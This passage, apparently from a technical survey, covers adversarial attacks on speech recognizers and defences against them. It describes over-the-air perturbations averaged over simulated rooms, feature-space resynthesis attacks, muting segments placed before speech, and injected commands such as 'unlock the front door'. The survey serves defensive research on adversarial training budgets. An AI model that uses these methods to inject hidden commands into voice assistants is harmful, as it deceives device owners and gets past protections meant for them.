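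The team also took the clips only from recordings on which all four attacks had succeeded, and at Φ = 12 only two speech recordings qualify. Unless the team ran further attacks, the speech part of the test and the 24 dB figure are based on the same two recordings.

Participants could also compare each attack with a clean version, rather than judging a single clip alone as in Qin and colleagues' study.

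### Masked input for newer recognizers

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Dompteur or an attack designed to break it, although the team released its code, trained models and a separate version of the filter. The closest extension is *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024), which applies the idea to Conformers (Transformers with added convolution layers). Shah and Raj trained the models on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech with different kinds of input, including one with every component below its masking threshold removed.

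They then ran Qin and colleagues' hidden attack on ten recordings. In the table, the SNR column gives the whole-clip SNR of the attacked audio, the next column gives the WER against the attacker's phrase, and the last column gives the average rise in WER under ordinary noise and distortion.

| Input to the recognizer | Clean WER | SNR | WER against the phrase | Rise under ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
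| Log-mel spectrogram (the usual choice) | 5.3% | 21.3 dB | 6.6% | 23.7 points |
| Plain log spectrogram | 4.7% | 15.0 dB | 3.7% | 21.9 points |
| Spectrogram with masked sound deleted | 5.7% | 10.8 dB | 19.1% | 26.8 points |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.3% | 8.6 dB | 0.0% | 21.0 points |

On the reference clip, the drop from 21.3 to 10.8 dB raises the perturbation's norm from 1.7 to 5.8. More than half of the drop in decibels came without masking, because the plain spectrogram alone lowered the figure to 15 dB. The plain spectrogram also did better than the masked one against untargeted PGD.

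Shah and Raj suspect that deleting components abruptly makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, which would make the masked input seem more robust than it is. Ten recordings are too few to settle this. Of the four inputs in the table, the masked one also performed worst in ordinary noise. Shah and Raj's own proposal, the difference of gammatones, imitates how the ear weakens its response to one frequency when neighbouring ones are present. It needs only a different set of filters and no threshold calculation.

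### When an audible attack is a failed attack

*Cocaine Noodles* (2015), an early paper on commands that machines understand and people don't, explains why audibility matters. Voice assistants of the time obeyed anyone, but an owner who heard a stranger give a command could stop it. An unintelligible command removes that protection, and Dompteur is meant to restore some of it.

This works only if somebody is present, notices the noise, connects it with the device and acts in time. Nobody is listening when a phone sits in an empty room or a service transcribes uploaded files in bulk. Someone who adds noise to a video to get past automatic moderation may not mind that viewers hear a hiss, as long as they can follow the speech.

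People may also hear the noise without understanding what it is. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), researchers played each of six attacked clips three times to 25 people. They told the listeners that the clips contained a voice and gave them phrases to choose from, yet for five of the six clips only one or two people picked the right phrase. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call Dompteur a first step toward their longer-term aim, a recognizer that outputs the attacker's phrase only when a person would hear it too.

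Untargeted attacks are also a problem, because the team never measured how much noise they need. The filter may even help them when Φ is positive. It computes its thresholds from the audio it receives, so an attacker could add a sound that raises the threshold to just below a speech component. The filter would then delete that component even though a person could still hear it. We don't know whether this would cause many errors, since the recognizer was trained on speech with such gaps.

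Some recent attacks are not designed to be inaudible. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who can detect the noise and will try to remove it, and requires only that the noise remain acceptable to listeners. Its perturbations raised the WER of HuBERT, one of the models used to build them, to 193%, while Gaussian noise with the same energy gave a WER of 10%. Making such an attack audible would not defeat it unless the noise became too loud for people to accept the recording.

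## Sound played in a room and the cost of averaging over rooms

Most of the attacks so far reach the recognizer as a file, so it receives exactly the samples the attacker calculated. A voice assistant gets its audio from a microphone, and the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound. Perturbations built for a file rarely work after these changes. When Qin and colleagues passed Carlini and Wagner's perturbations and their own hidden ones through simulated rooms, none of them produced the attacker's phrase.

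An attacker who wants a perturbation to work when played in a real room searches for one that works across many rooms, which makes the noise louder and the search slower. A trainer defending against played sound has to decide how much of that search to include in the training loop.

### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly, and audio sampled at 16 kHz contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. Attack programs filter the perturbation during the search because any part outside the band that gets through has no effect. They assume quite different bands. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) keeps 50 to 8,000 Hz. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) draws the band at random because devices differ, with a lower edge up to 1,000 Hz and an upper edge between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz.

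Playing the sound louder helps only up to a point. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) reports high error rates at the loudest settings because the recording clipped the peaks.

The microphone also picks up weaker copies of the sound, which arrive after the direct sound because they have bounced off walls and furniture. Reverberation time measures how long these reflections last. It is the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB after its source stops, and it was between 0.42 and 0.80 seconds in the rooms where Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) played the attacks in *IMPERIO*.

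The microphone also picks up background noise. Liu and colleagues measured 42 dB in a quiet office, 60 dB in an apartment with a loud air conditioner, and 66 dB in a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour.

### Convolution with a room impulse response

A room impulse response, written h, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played one sample of size 1 and then silence. Researchers usually predict what the room does to any other sound by assuming, as *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) does, that the room is linear and time-invariant. Linear means that the response to two sounds together is the sum of the responses to each. Time-invariant means that the room doesn't change while the sound plays, which is only roughly true if people are walking around.

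Under these assumptions, every sample of the played signal sets off its own scaled copy of h, and the microphone records the sum. This operation is convolution, written x * h:

(x * h)(n) = h(0) × x(n) + h(1) × x(n − 1) + h(2) × x(n − 2) + …

Take a toy room with three values, or taps, h = (1, 0.5, 0.25). The loudspeaker plays the samples 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1.

| Sample | Direct sound | First echo | Second echo | Recorded |
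|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The second sample has vanished because the echo of the first one cancels it. Speech survives such distortion fairly well because the recognizer has learned what words sound like in many conditions. A perturbation is more fragile because it depends on the exact values of thousands of samples, which the room mixes together. A real room response is also much longer than three taps, with about 6,400 at a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds.

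### Simulating rooms with mirror images

Recording impulse responses takes equipment and access to rooms, so most attackers simulate them with the image-source method, which Allen and Berkley published in 1979. The method treats each wall as a mirror. A sound that bounces once arrives as if it had come straight from the loudspeaker's mirror image behind the wall, so the program only needs the distance to that image to simulate the echo. Mirror images of the mirror images account for sounds that bounce more than once.

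Suppose a loudspeaker and a microphone are 2 metres apart, each 1 metre from the same wall. The loudspeaker's image in the wall is then 2.83 metres from the microphone. Its sound travels 0.83 metres farther than the direct sound and arrives 2.4 milliseconds later, or about 39 samples. Spreading over the longer distance reduces its amplitude to 0.71 of the direct sound's. If the wall reflects 0.7 of the amplitude, the echo has about half the amplitude of the direct sound. The program adds a tap of 0.5 at sample 39 and goes on to the next image.

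Schönherr and colleagues describe a simulated room with ten numbers: its length, width and height, the three coordinates each of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. An attacker can generate as many rooms as needed by drawing these numbers at random. The rooms are empty boxes, though Protopopov added a smaller box to represent a sofa and gave one wall the properties of cloth to represent a curtain.

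### The objective

Expectation over transformation, which the noise defences needed so that attackers could average over random noise, comes from work on images. Athalye and colleagues used it to make a printed plastic turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the transformation is the room:

minimize over δ: E over h [ L((x + δ) * h, phrase) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

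L is the recognizer's loss for the attacker's phrase, and E is the average over the rooms the attacker expects. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so at each step the program samples one or more rooms and uses the gradients of the loss in those rooms.

With one random room per step, the gradient is right on average but can be wrong at any one step. Suppose one sample of δ has gradients of 3, 1 and −1 in three rooms. The average is 1, but a program that draws the third room moves the sample the wrong way. Over thousands of small steps these errors mostly cancel. Averaging M rooms at every step shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of √M but takes M times as many passes through the network.

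### Four attacks built for unknown rooms

Published attacks differ in how many room responses they use and how often they change them. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma used a fixed number of recorded responses. Qin and colleagues drew one simulated room per step, while Schönherr and colleagues kept each simulated room for ten steps. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) used eight new simulated rooms at every step. The table gives results without tuning to the test room, except that Yakura and Sakuma chose their final versions by playing them in the room where they tested.

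| Attack | Recognizer | Rooms | Really played? | Attacker's exact phrase | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 615 recorded responses | Yes, from 0.5 m and by FM radio | 100% for the chosen versions | SNR 0.2 to 13.4 dB |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | 1,000 simulated rooms | No | 63% to 65% in new simulated rooms | L-infinity bound above 0.009 |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | New simulated room every 10 steps | Yes, from about 3 m | 5 of 20 at best | Segmental SNR 3 to 8 dB |
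| Ettenhofer and colleagues | SpeechBrain encoder-decoder | 8 new simulated rooms per step | Yes, from 0.5 to 3 m | 0% | SNR 16 dB |

Yakura and Sakuma hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second music clips. Their search produced 500 intermediate versions of each attack, and they played every version ten times. This took more than 18 hours for each combination of clip and phrase. The table reports the quietest version that worked all ten times, so the 100% success rate is a result of this selection. An attacker would need access to the target room, or one much like it, to choose a version the same way. If the attack only has to work half the time, the added noise can be up to 6 dB quieter relative to the music.

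Their test of the attack's components is more useful to a defender. They confined the perturbation to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, averaged over the recorded impulse responses, and added white noise to imitate the equipment. Without the impulse responses, the phrase "hello world" needed an SNR of about −4 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice the energy of the music. With them, the attack worked with a much quieter perturbation, at an SNR of 9.3 dB in a Bach cello piece and 11.8 dB in a pop song. Removing either the band limit or the noise made the attack fail every time.

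Qin and colleagues attacked full sentences, first searching for a small perturbation that worked in one random room at a time. They then loosened the L-infinity bound by 300 or 400 on the 16-bit scale (0.009 or 0.012) and ran 4,000 more steps, counting the attack as successful only when it worked in ten random rooms at once. They tested on 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms. Adding a masking penalty lowered the success rate to 50%.

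The reverberation hurt ordinary speech too. Lingvo's WER on clean recordings rose from 4.5% to 15.4% in the simulated rooms, slightly above the 14.5% WER for attacked audio measured against the attacker's target sentences. The recognizer therefore transcribed the attacker's sentences about as accurately as it transcribed ordinary speech. But everyone in the listening test heard noise in these attacks, and 83% still heard it after the masking penalty was added. Qin and colleagues say the attacks do not fully work when played aloud.

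Schönherr and colleagues were the first of these teams to play their attacks in several rooms without adapting them to any particular room. They simulated rooms 2 to 15 metres long and wide, with reverberation times up to one second, and ran at most 2,000 optimization steps. They made 20 attacks for each setting, dropped those that clipped too much to play, and played the rest five times each in a laboratory with adjustable walls.

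Lengthening the simulated response from 512 taps (32 milliseconds) to 8,192 taps (half a second) lowered the WER against the attacker's phrase from 42% to 33% at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds and from 92% to 69% at 0.65 seconds. The longer response also lowered the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB and took four times as long to compute.

The same method produced one or two exact successes out of 20 in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. One attack worked with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

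Schönherr and colleagues conclude that knowing the room doesn't help the attacker. Their WERs on speech support this, since attacks built for random rooms had a WER of 42% and attacks tailored to the laboratory had 65%, where lower is better for the attacker. The counts of exact successes support it less clearly, because each kind of attack succeeded 6 times out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong.

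Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite in their own office. Their attack, built to be robust but not hidden, looked strong in simulation. For the phrase "please open the door", 86% of simulated playbacks gave the exact phrase. When they played the same files from half a metre away, the exact phrase never appeared and WER was 95%. They then narrowed the simulated reverberation times to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the range that seemed to fit the office. WER fell to 75%, and 8.4% of playbacks gave the exact phrase. (One of their tables seems to swap the labels of two attacks. The 95% figure matches the text and the other tables.)

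They suspect that the simulation lacked the frequency response of the loudspeaker and the microphone. This fits Yakura and Sakuma's finding that the attack failed without a band limit. Whether or not they are right, a defender who tests only in simulation learns little about how dangerous an attack is in a room.

Ettenhofer and colleagues also tested how many rooms the search needs. When they replaced the fresh rooms with a fixed pool of 32, WER in new simulated rooms rose from 11% to over 80%. With a pool of 128, it was about 48%. Results were similar whether the pool came from many rooms or from one room with the loudspeaker and microphone in different places, probably because moving them changes the response as much as changing rooms does.

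### Playback tests in 2026

Protopopov averaged over many more rooms, using more than 700 simulated ones at every step. The attack targeted wav2vec 2.0 and was played from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The best version produced the exact phrase in 4 of 10 playbacks and took 11.5 hours to build. Without the room simulation, WER was 87% and no playback worked. Without random time shifts, which keep the perturbation from depending on where the recognizer's frames begin, 1 of 10 playbacks worked.

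Adding a masking penalty seemed to make the attacks more reliable as well as quieter, which surprised Protopopov. The extra computing time probably explains the greater reliability. The program raises the penalty only after the recognizer outputs the target phrase in every simulated room, so an attack with a penalty runs for many more steps than the version without one, which took an hour. Listeners still heard the result as noise.

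An attacker can resynthesize speech instead of adding noise to it. In a test of this attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, playback and rerecording alone gave a WER of 7.45%, and the attack raised it to 78.23%.

### How a digital budget relates to a physical one

All these results use a perturbation that went into a loudspeaker, while a recognizer trained on files has a budget for what comes out of a microphone. Linearity connects the two. If the loudspeaker plays x + δ in a room with response h, and the background noise is n, the microphone receives

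(x + δ) * h + n = x * h + δ * h + n

The recognizer therefore gets reverberant speech plus the perturbation as the room has changed it. To bound the size of δ * h, split δ into frequencies. Convolution multiplies the amplitude at each frequency by a fixed number, the room's gain at that frequency. In the toy room, a very low tone hardly changes from one sample to the next, so the echoes add up and the gain is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. At 8,000 Hz the samples alternate in sign, and the gain is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The energy of a signal is the sum of the energies at its frequencies, so if G is the largest gain at any frequency,

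‖δ * h‖² ≤ G² × ‖δ‖²

If an attacker plays a perturbation 30 dB below the reference clip, with a norm of 0.63, its norm at the microphone in the toy room is at most 1.75 × 0.63 = 1.1. A recognizer that transcribes the reverberant clip correctly under every perturbation of norm up to 1.1 will withstand this attack, however the attacker computed the perturbation and however many rooms they averaged over. Background noise counts toward that limit unless it is already in the clip from which the perturbation is measured.

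The perturbation radius must be measured from x * h. Robustness around the dry recording x doesn't help much, because the echoes in the toy room can move the reference clip by as much as 0.75 × 20 = 15, far larger than any radius that trainers use.

The room can also change the SNR. Suppose it halves the norm of the speech but doubles the amplitude at one frequency, and the attacker puts the whole perturbation at that frequency. At the microphone, the speech then has a norm of 10 and the perturbation a norm of 1.26, so the SNR is 18 dB, down from 30 dB in the file. A trainer who sets the budget by SNR should use the SNR at the microphone.

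An L-infinity bound carries over less well. No sample of δ * h can exceed ε times the sum of the absolute values of the taps. That sum is 1.75 in the toy room, the same as G, because all three taps are positive. A real response has thousands of taps of both signs, and the sum can be many times larger than the gain at any frequency.

The argument also depends on the equipment behaving linearly. A loudspeaker driven too hard does not behave linearly, and neither does a phone that adjusts its recording volume or suppresses noise before the recognizer gets the audio.

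Even with perfect equipment, the radius may be too small. Yakura and Sakuma's quietest fully successful attack had an SNR of 13.4 dB, which corresponds to a norm of 4.3 on the reference clip. Nafez and colleagues' training perturbations at 22 dB had norms of at most 1.6.

No amount of training with an L2 ball can close this gap. Suppose two versions of the reference clip differ only in the last tenth of a second, where one speaker says "on" and the other says "off", both at an RMS level of 0.07. The difference between the recordings has a norm of about 4. A perturbation with a norm of 2, or 20 dB, takes either one to the midpoint between them, where the recognizer can't be right about both. An attacker with a budget of 4.3 could replace one word with the other, and anyone listening would hear the change. To cover played attacks at their published loudness, a trainer needs a narrower threat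 model than a ball of that size.

### A separate loudspeaker

An attacker often can't edit the speech and can only play a sound while someone else is talking. The microphone then receives x * h₁ + δ * h₂, where h₁ is the response from the speaker's mouth and h₂ the response from the attacker's loudspeaker. The same bound holds with the largest gain of h₂. Starting the sound earlier or later doesn't change its L2 norm, so an L2 ball covers every delay.

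Direct sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance from its source doubles, so a loudspeaker 10 centimetres from the microphone has a 20 dB advantage over a person speaking equally loudly from a metre away. An attacker can also turn up the volume. A budget for the signal that enters the loudspeaker therefore means little, because only the level at the microphone matters.

Szurley and Kolter tested the simplest version, in which one loudspeaker played speech and another, 10 centimetres away, played a perturbation meant to make DeepSpeech output "open the door". This worked in 3 of 4 trials. The microphone was 15 centimetres from the loudspeakers in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb reflections, so the test provides almost no evidence about the effect of reverberation.

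Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) ran a much harder test in *Adversarial Music*, attacking the part of Amazon's Alexa that detects its wake word. Amazon's model was secret, so they attacked a copy they had built from Amazon's published descriptions. The perturbation was synthetic guitar music. PGD adjusted the pitch and volume of each note, averaging over simulated rooms, and a masking penalty made the music less noticeable. They then played the music from a laptop while two people said "Alexa" from different distances.

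The wake word measured 70 decibels on a sound meter. With adversarial music at the same level, Alexa responded to 20 of 270 attempts. With the music at 40 decibels, it responded to 107. The score that combines missed wake words and false alarms fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. Alexa still responded nearly every time when ordinary guitar music played at 70 decibels, so loudness alone did not cause the failures. The adversarial music had no effect when the team left simulated rooms out of the search, or when it began a second after the wake word.

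The loudest setting plays the music at the same level as the speech (0 dB). On the reference clip x, this is an L2 radius of 20, which equals the clip's own norm. A ball that large contains −x, which would cancel the speech and leave silence. A person playing guitar notes from across the room can't produce −x, because they would need to know the exact waveform of the speech before anyone speaks. The useful budget is the one Li and colleagues gave their own attack, a set of notes with limits on pitch and volume, passed through a room. Training on perturbations from this set might well protect against guitar music but nothing else.

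Liu and colleagues shape their attack to resemble an ordinary sound, a phone notification or a car horn. It lasts about a second and plays just before speech or in a pause. Their program averages over 271 measured room responses, with random silence of up to two seconds on either side of the sound. The attack made the base version of Whisper begin its transcript with a chosen phrase, such as "unlock the front door", in 92% of trials in an office, 90% in an apartment and 83% in a moving car.

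These success rates are much higher than those of the earlier attacks, with less precise timing, but the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 centimetres from the laptop in the indoor tests. The reported SNRs of 13 to 25 dB compare the attack with the notification or horn it imitates, so they don't measure its level relative to the speech. In one demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same conversation and left out the injected phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people wouldn't notice the attack, but Zoom is another recognizer, so the omission is better evidence that the attack didn't transfer.

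### What averaging would cost in training

If every attack step averages over M rooms, K steps need K × M passes through the network instead of K, and the weight update needs at least one more. Ten steps with eight rooms take 81 passes, compared with 11 for ordinary ten-step training.

At the speed of Nafez and colleagues' ten-step training of Whisper-medium, averaging over eight rooms per step would take about 20 hours for each pass through 30 hours of audio, 48 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. With the 700 rooms that Protopopov used, one pass would take more than 70 days. Convolution adds little time because it can be computed quickly with a Fourier transform.

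A trainer can avoid most of the expense, because the average is the attacker's problem. An attacker who doesn't know the room has to settle on one δ for all rooms. In any given room, an attacker who knows it can do at least as much damage:

E over h [ max over δ of L((x + δ) * h, y) ] ≥ max over δ of E over h [ L((x + δ) * h, y) ]

So the trainer can draw one room for each recording, keep it for all K steps, and train on the perturbation for that room. Over many updates the network meets many rooms, and the cost stays at K + 1 passes. The price is that the network trains against an attacker stronger than most real ones, which could raise the error rate on clean speech. (The inequality holds for the true maximum, and PGD only approximates it.)

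| Training method | Passes per update, K = 10 | What it trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation as data augmentation | 1 | Echoes, with no attacker |
| PGD added to the reverberant recording | 11 | Any perturbation within the radius at the microphone |
| PGD through one fixed room per recording | 11 | A played attack by someone who knows the room |
| PGD with a new room at every step | 11 | A rough version of the unknown-room attack |
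| PGD averaged over 8 rooms per step | 81 | A played attack by someone who doesn't know the room |

The method in the second row doesn't simulate a room inside the attack loop. It adds reverberation to the recording and then runs ordinary digital PGD on the result, as the energy bound requires. Some of the search is wasted on perturbations that no loudspeaker could produce, such as noise at frequencies it can't play. The method in the third row searches only sounds that can reach the microphone, which is probably a better use of eleven passes when the radius has to be large.

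Averaging over eight rooms makes more sense in testing than in training, because a test measures what a realistic attacker can achieve and runs only once. Even in testing, ten steps would be far too few. Ettenhofer and colleagues ran at least 5,000 steps for each attack, so each attack was optimized over about 40,000 simulated rooms.

Developers already use the method in the row that takes the least compute. Yakura and Sakuma cite a 2015 method that trains recognizers on speech convolved with impulse responses so that they cope with reverberation. This training is worthwhile even without attacks, since Lingvo's WER rose from 4.5% to 15.4% in simulated rooms. It is a weak defence, though. The recognizers that Pizzi and colleagues trained with echo, noise and speed changes were only slightly harder to attack, and those attacks were digital.

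Nobody appears to have published a recognizer adversarially trained with simulated rooms in the attack loop, although the idea is old and one may exist under another name. Yakura and Sakuma listed adversarial training as future work in 2018. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues again proposed training on attacks distorted by rooms but did not try it. They expect it to lengthen training substantially and possibly make the recognizer worse on ordinary speech.

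## Attacks that no waveform bound covers

Most budgets limit a signal that the attacker adds to a recording. An attacker can instead convert the recording into a description of the speech, change the description and synthesize new audio from it. The result sounds like the same person saying the same words, but its samples no longer match the original's, so a limit on added noise doesn't describe the change. The June 2026 study *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested such an attack on recognizers adversarially trained against waveform perturbations. Their WER was below 10% under PGD and around 70% under the new attack.

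### Changing features instead of samples

The attack first runs the recording through WavLM, which produces a feature vector for every 20 milliseconds of speech. It adds a change Δ to these features and gives them to HiFi-GAN, a vocoder (a network that turns features back into sound):

x_adv = V(E(x) + Δ)

E is WavLM and V is the vocoder, and the attack changes neither model's weights. It takes fifty gradient steps on Δ to raise the loss of an undefended Whisper-small on the correct transcript. One penalty discourages features that jump from frame to frame, and another discourages energy above 6,000 Hz, both relative to the clean recording. Removing the penalties made the audio sound worse and the attack weaker. The penalties probably steer the search toward features that the vocoder can turn into speech.

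The budget is a relative size in feature space:

‖Δ‖ / ‖E(x)‖ ≤ 0.1

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all the features. The reference clip has 500 frames of 1,024 features each, so Δ contains 512,000 numbers. Its norm can be at most a tenth of the norm of the clip's features. If the frames have equal norms, the attacker could change every frame by 10% of its norm, or use the whole budget to change 5 of the 500 frames by 100%, although the penalty on jumps discourages the latter.

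A ratio of one tenth would be 20 dB if these were audio samples, but the ratio here doesn't correspond to any noise level.

### Why the norms can't be matched

Even when Δ is zero, the vocoder changes the waveform. Its output has a similar spectrum, but the phase (the timing of the individual waves) can differ. If the new version of the reference clip has the same norm of 20 and is uncorrelated with the original, the difference between them has a norm of 20 × √2, or about 28. The SNR is then −3 dB, even though the two recordings may sound nearly the same. An L-infinity bound of 0.02, the largest the study allowed for PGD, limits the norm of the difference to 8.

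The resynthesis alone does little harm. Without the part of the objective that attacks Whisper, WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% on the original recordings. The errors therefore come from the chosen change to the features, which a waveform norm can't separate from the harmless difference in phase.

*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) attacks spectrograms and rebuilds the audio from them. It warns that SNR is misleading when the reconstruction is noisy, because that noise hides the perturbation.

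For these reasons, the 2026 team writes that exact norm matching "is not meaningful" across added noise, sounds placed before the speech, and resynthesis. Instead, they applied the quality floor of 2.5 that they had used to choose the PGD bound to every attack. The floor is based on DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS, three neural networks that predict how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5.

The floor limited some attacks more than others. PGD with momentum scored 2.52 on two of the networks, so a louder version would probably have fallen below the floor. Plain PGD scored at least 2.76 on all three, but the team tried no bound above 0.02, so a louder PGD attack might have stayed above the floor and done more damage.

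### What happened to Whisper

The table gives the results for Whisper-small on 999 LibriSpeech recordings. The defended version had adversarial training with token cross-entropy.

| Attack | WER, undefended | WER, defended | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| PGD with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
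| PGD with momentum and smoothed gradients | 78.84% | 30.29% | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| Muting segment before the speech | 99.52% | 6.11% | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.73 |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |

Adversarial training lowered the WER by 52 points under PGD but by only 4 under the feature attack. Three other forms of adversarial training gave similar results, with WERs of 67% to 71% under the feature attack. AudioPure, a defence that cleans the input with a generative model, also gave a similar result (70.86%).

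The 8.69% overstates the protection against waveform noise, because the team computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small and then played the same audio to the defended versions. An attacker with the defended model's weights would do better. Even among the transferred attacks, PGD with momentum nearly doubled the defended model's WER relative to plain PGD at the same bound of 0.02, and smoothing the gradients doubled it again. This suggests that the 8.69% reflects the weakness of plain PGD as well as the strength of the defence. Nafez and colleagues measured an average WER of 42.8% under transferred attacks after standard adversarial fine-tuning, though with different models, languages and budgets.

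The feature attack was limited in the same way, so its 71.26% is probably not the worst case either. The comparison between attacks is fair in that all of them came from the same model, but the table doesn't show that adversarial training has solved the problem of waveform noise and left only resynthesis.

The attack also worked on recognizers unlike the one used to build it. WER was 53% on the large Whisper model, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and 40% on a HuBERT recognizer. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are pretrained in much the same way as WavLM, which may explain part of the transfer.

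In Chinese, the defended model's character error rate was 15% under PGD and 67% under the feature attack. The Chinese results need more caution than the rest of the study because some of the figures are probably wrong. With AudioPure in place, the error rate was 27.67% on clean recordings but only 5.96% on recordings with a muting segment in front, and an attack shouldn't make transcription more accurate.

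### Ten listeners and three voices

A resynthesized recording could cause errors because its words have become unclear, rather than because of a weakness in the recognizer. To check this, the team asked ten volunteers to transcribe the attacked audio. Their WER was 5.47%, so the words were still intelligible, although there is no figure for the same people on clean audio.

The volunteers also compared 100 pairs of clean and attacked clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. They heard another 100 attacked clips without the originals and noticed no distortion in 92%.

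The test had only ten listeners, so the 14% of pairs in which somebody heard a difference could come from all ten equally or from two careful ones who heard it in 70% of their pairs. Which of these is true would matter to an attacker. The test also doesn't seem to have included pairs of identical clips, which would show how often people report a difference that isn't there. Ettenhofer and colleagues had a similar control when they asked 25 people whether single recordings were clean. Listeners called 82% of the originals clean and 36% of the attacked versions that hid their noise under speech, so the 36% should be compared with 82% rather than 100%.

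For the playback test, the team recorded 100 sentences from three speakers, attacked the recordings, played them through a loudspeaker and rerecorded them on smartphones. The attack raised WER from 7.45% to 78.23%, a 71-point gap that is far too large to be sampling error. The test used only three speakers, indoors and at one fixed volume, so it provides little evidence about other rooms, distances or background noise.

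The result is surprising because the attack did not simulate rooms during its search, and most perturbations built without room simulation fail when played. The likely reason is that the errors come from speech-like changes, which recognizers have learned to preserve through echoes, and not from exact sample values. The attacker has to play the whole altered recording, so this test doesn't cover live speech.

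### Sound placed before the speech

An attacker can put a short sound before the speech without changing any of the speech samples. Lu and colleagues tried this in 2021 with four-second sounds. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper transcribe nothing.

Whisper ends each transcript with a special token that means "stop". Raina and colleagues searched for one audio segment, with amplitude capped at 0.02, that makes this token the most likely first output when placed before any recording. The segment muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of unseen LibriSpeech recordings, depending on which of eight Whisper models they attacked, and a random segment of the same kind muted none. The recordings that were not muted were mostly long.

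The SNR within the added segment is minus infinity, because there is no speech underneath it. But on the reference clip, the 10,240 added samples have a norm of at most 2.0, which is 20 dB below the whole clip. If the pause before the speech has a background level of 0.002, a segment at this limit is 20 dB louder than that background, and a listener would hear a burst of static.

A waveform bound can cover a prepended segment if the trainer first adds silence before the speech. With 0.64 seconds of silence in front of the reference clip, the muting segment becomes an ordinary perturbation within an L-infinity bound of 0.02 that is zero once the speech begins. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* found that on two small Whisper models the amplitude cap can drop to about 0.005 and the length to about 0.4 seconds before the attack loses most of its power. Such a segment has an L2 norm of 0.4, so it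 would fit inside the L2 ball of radius 0.63 that 30 dB allows.

In the table, adversarial training cut the WER under the muting segment from 99.52% to 6.11%, close to the clean figure. This may be because the segment is fragile rather than because waveform training protects against muting. Muting segments rarely transfer between Whisper models. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, a segment built on one size of Whisper muted no recordings on another. Adversarial training also produces a different model, and the team did not search for a new segment on it. A low-pass filter lowered the WER to 7.52% without any training. Raina and colleagues built segments that worked on several models at once, so an attacker could include an adversarially trained copy of Whisper in the search.

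Newer models need longer segments. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 0.64-second segment had no muting effect on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, while a 3.2-second segment muted 99.9% of recordings. Another segment, built to silence only some speakers, muted 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men.

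An attacker can insert a phrase into the transcript without suppressing the speaker's words. Liu and colleagues played phrase-inserting segments in rooms and also tested them digitally on 13 recognizers, where they succeeded in 97.6% of trials on average and left the rest of the transcript nearly unchanged. The segments also succeeded at least 94% of the time on CTC recognizers, which Lu and colleagues had found almost immune to attacks that replace the whole transcript. CTC treats each frame more or less separately, so a sound at the start can add words there but can't stop the network from transcribing what follows.

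### Should a quality score be the budget?

A quality score can compare attacks that share no norm, and it is closer to what a real attacker worries about. But it has problems that a norm doesn't.

The three networks score a recording without comparing it to the original, so a clean recording of a different sentence would easily meet the quality floor. A quality budget must therefore also require that the words stay the same. In the feature attack, the limit of 0.1 and the volunteers' transcripts enforce this.

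Short sounds also have little effect on a score for the whole clip. Clips with the muting segment scored within 0.08 points of clean audio on all three networks because they were almost entirely untouched speech. Listeners gave Liu and colleagues' imitation notifications and car horns average naturalness ratings of 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

The floor of 2.5 is also a loose limit. Speech attacked at a bound of 0.02 scored only 1.59 on PESQ in Prescott and colleagues' tests, yet plain PGD at the same nominal bound passed the floor on all three networks. Clean recordings score 3.08 on DNSMOS and 3.76 on UTMOS, so the same floor allows a drop of about 0.6 points on DNSMOS and 1.3 on UTMOS.

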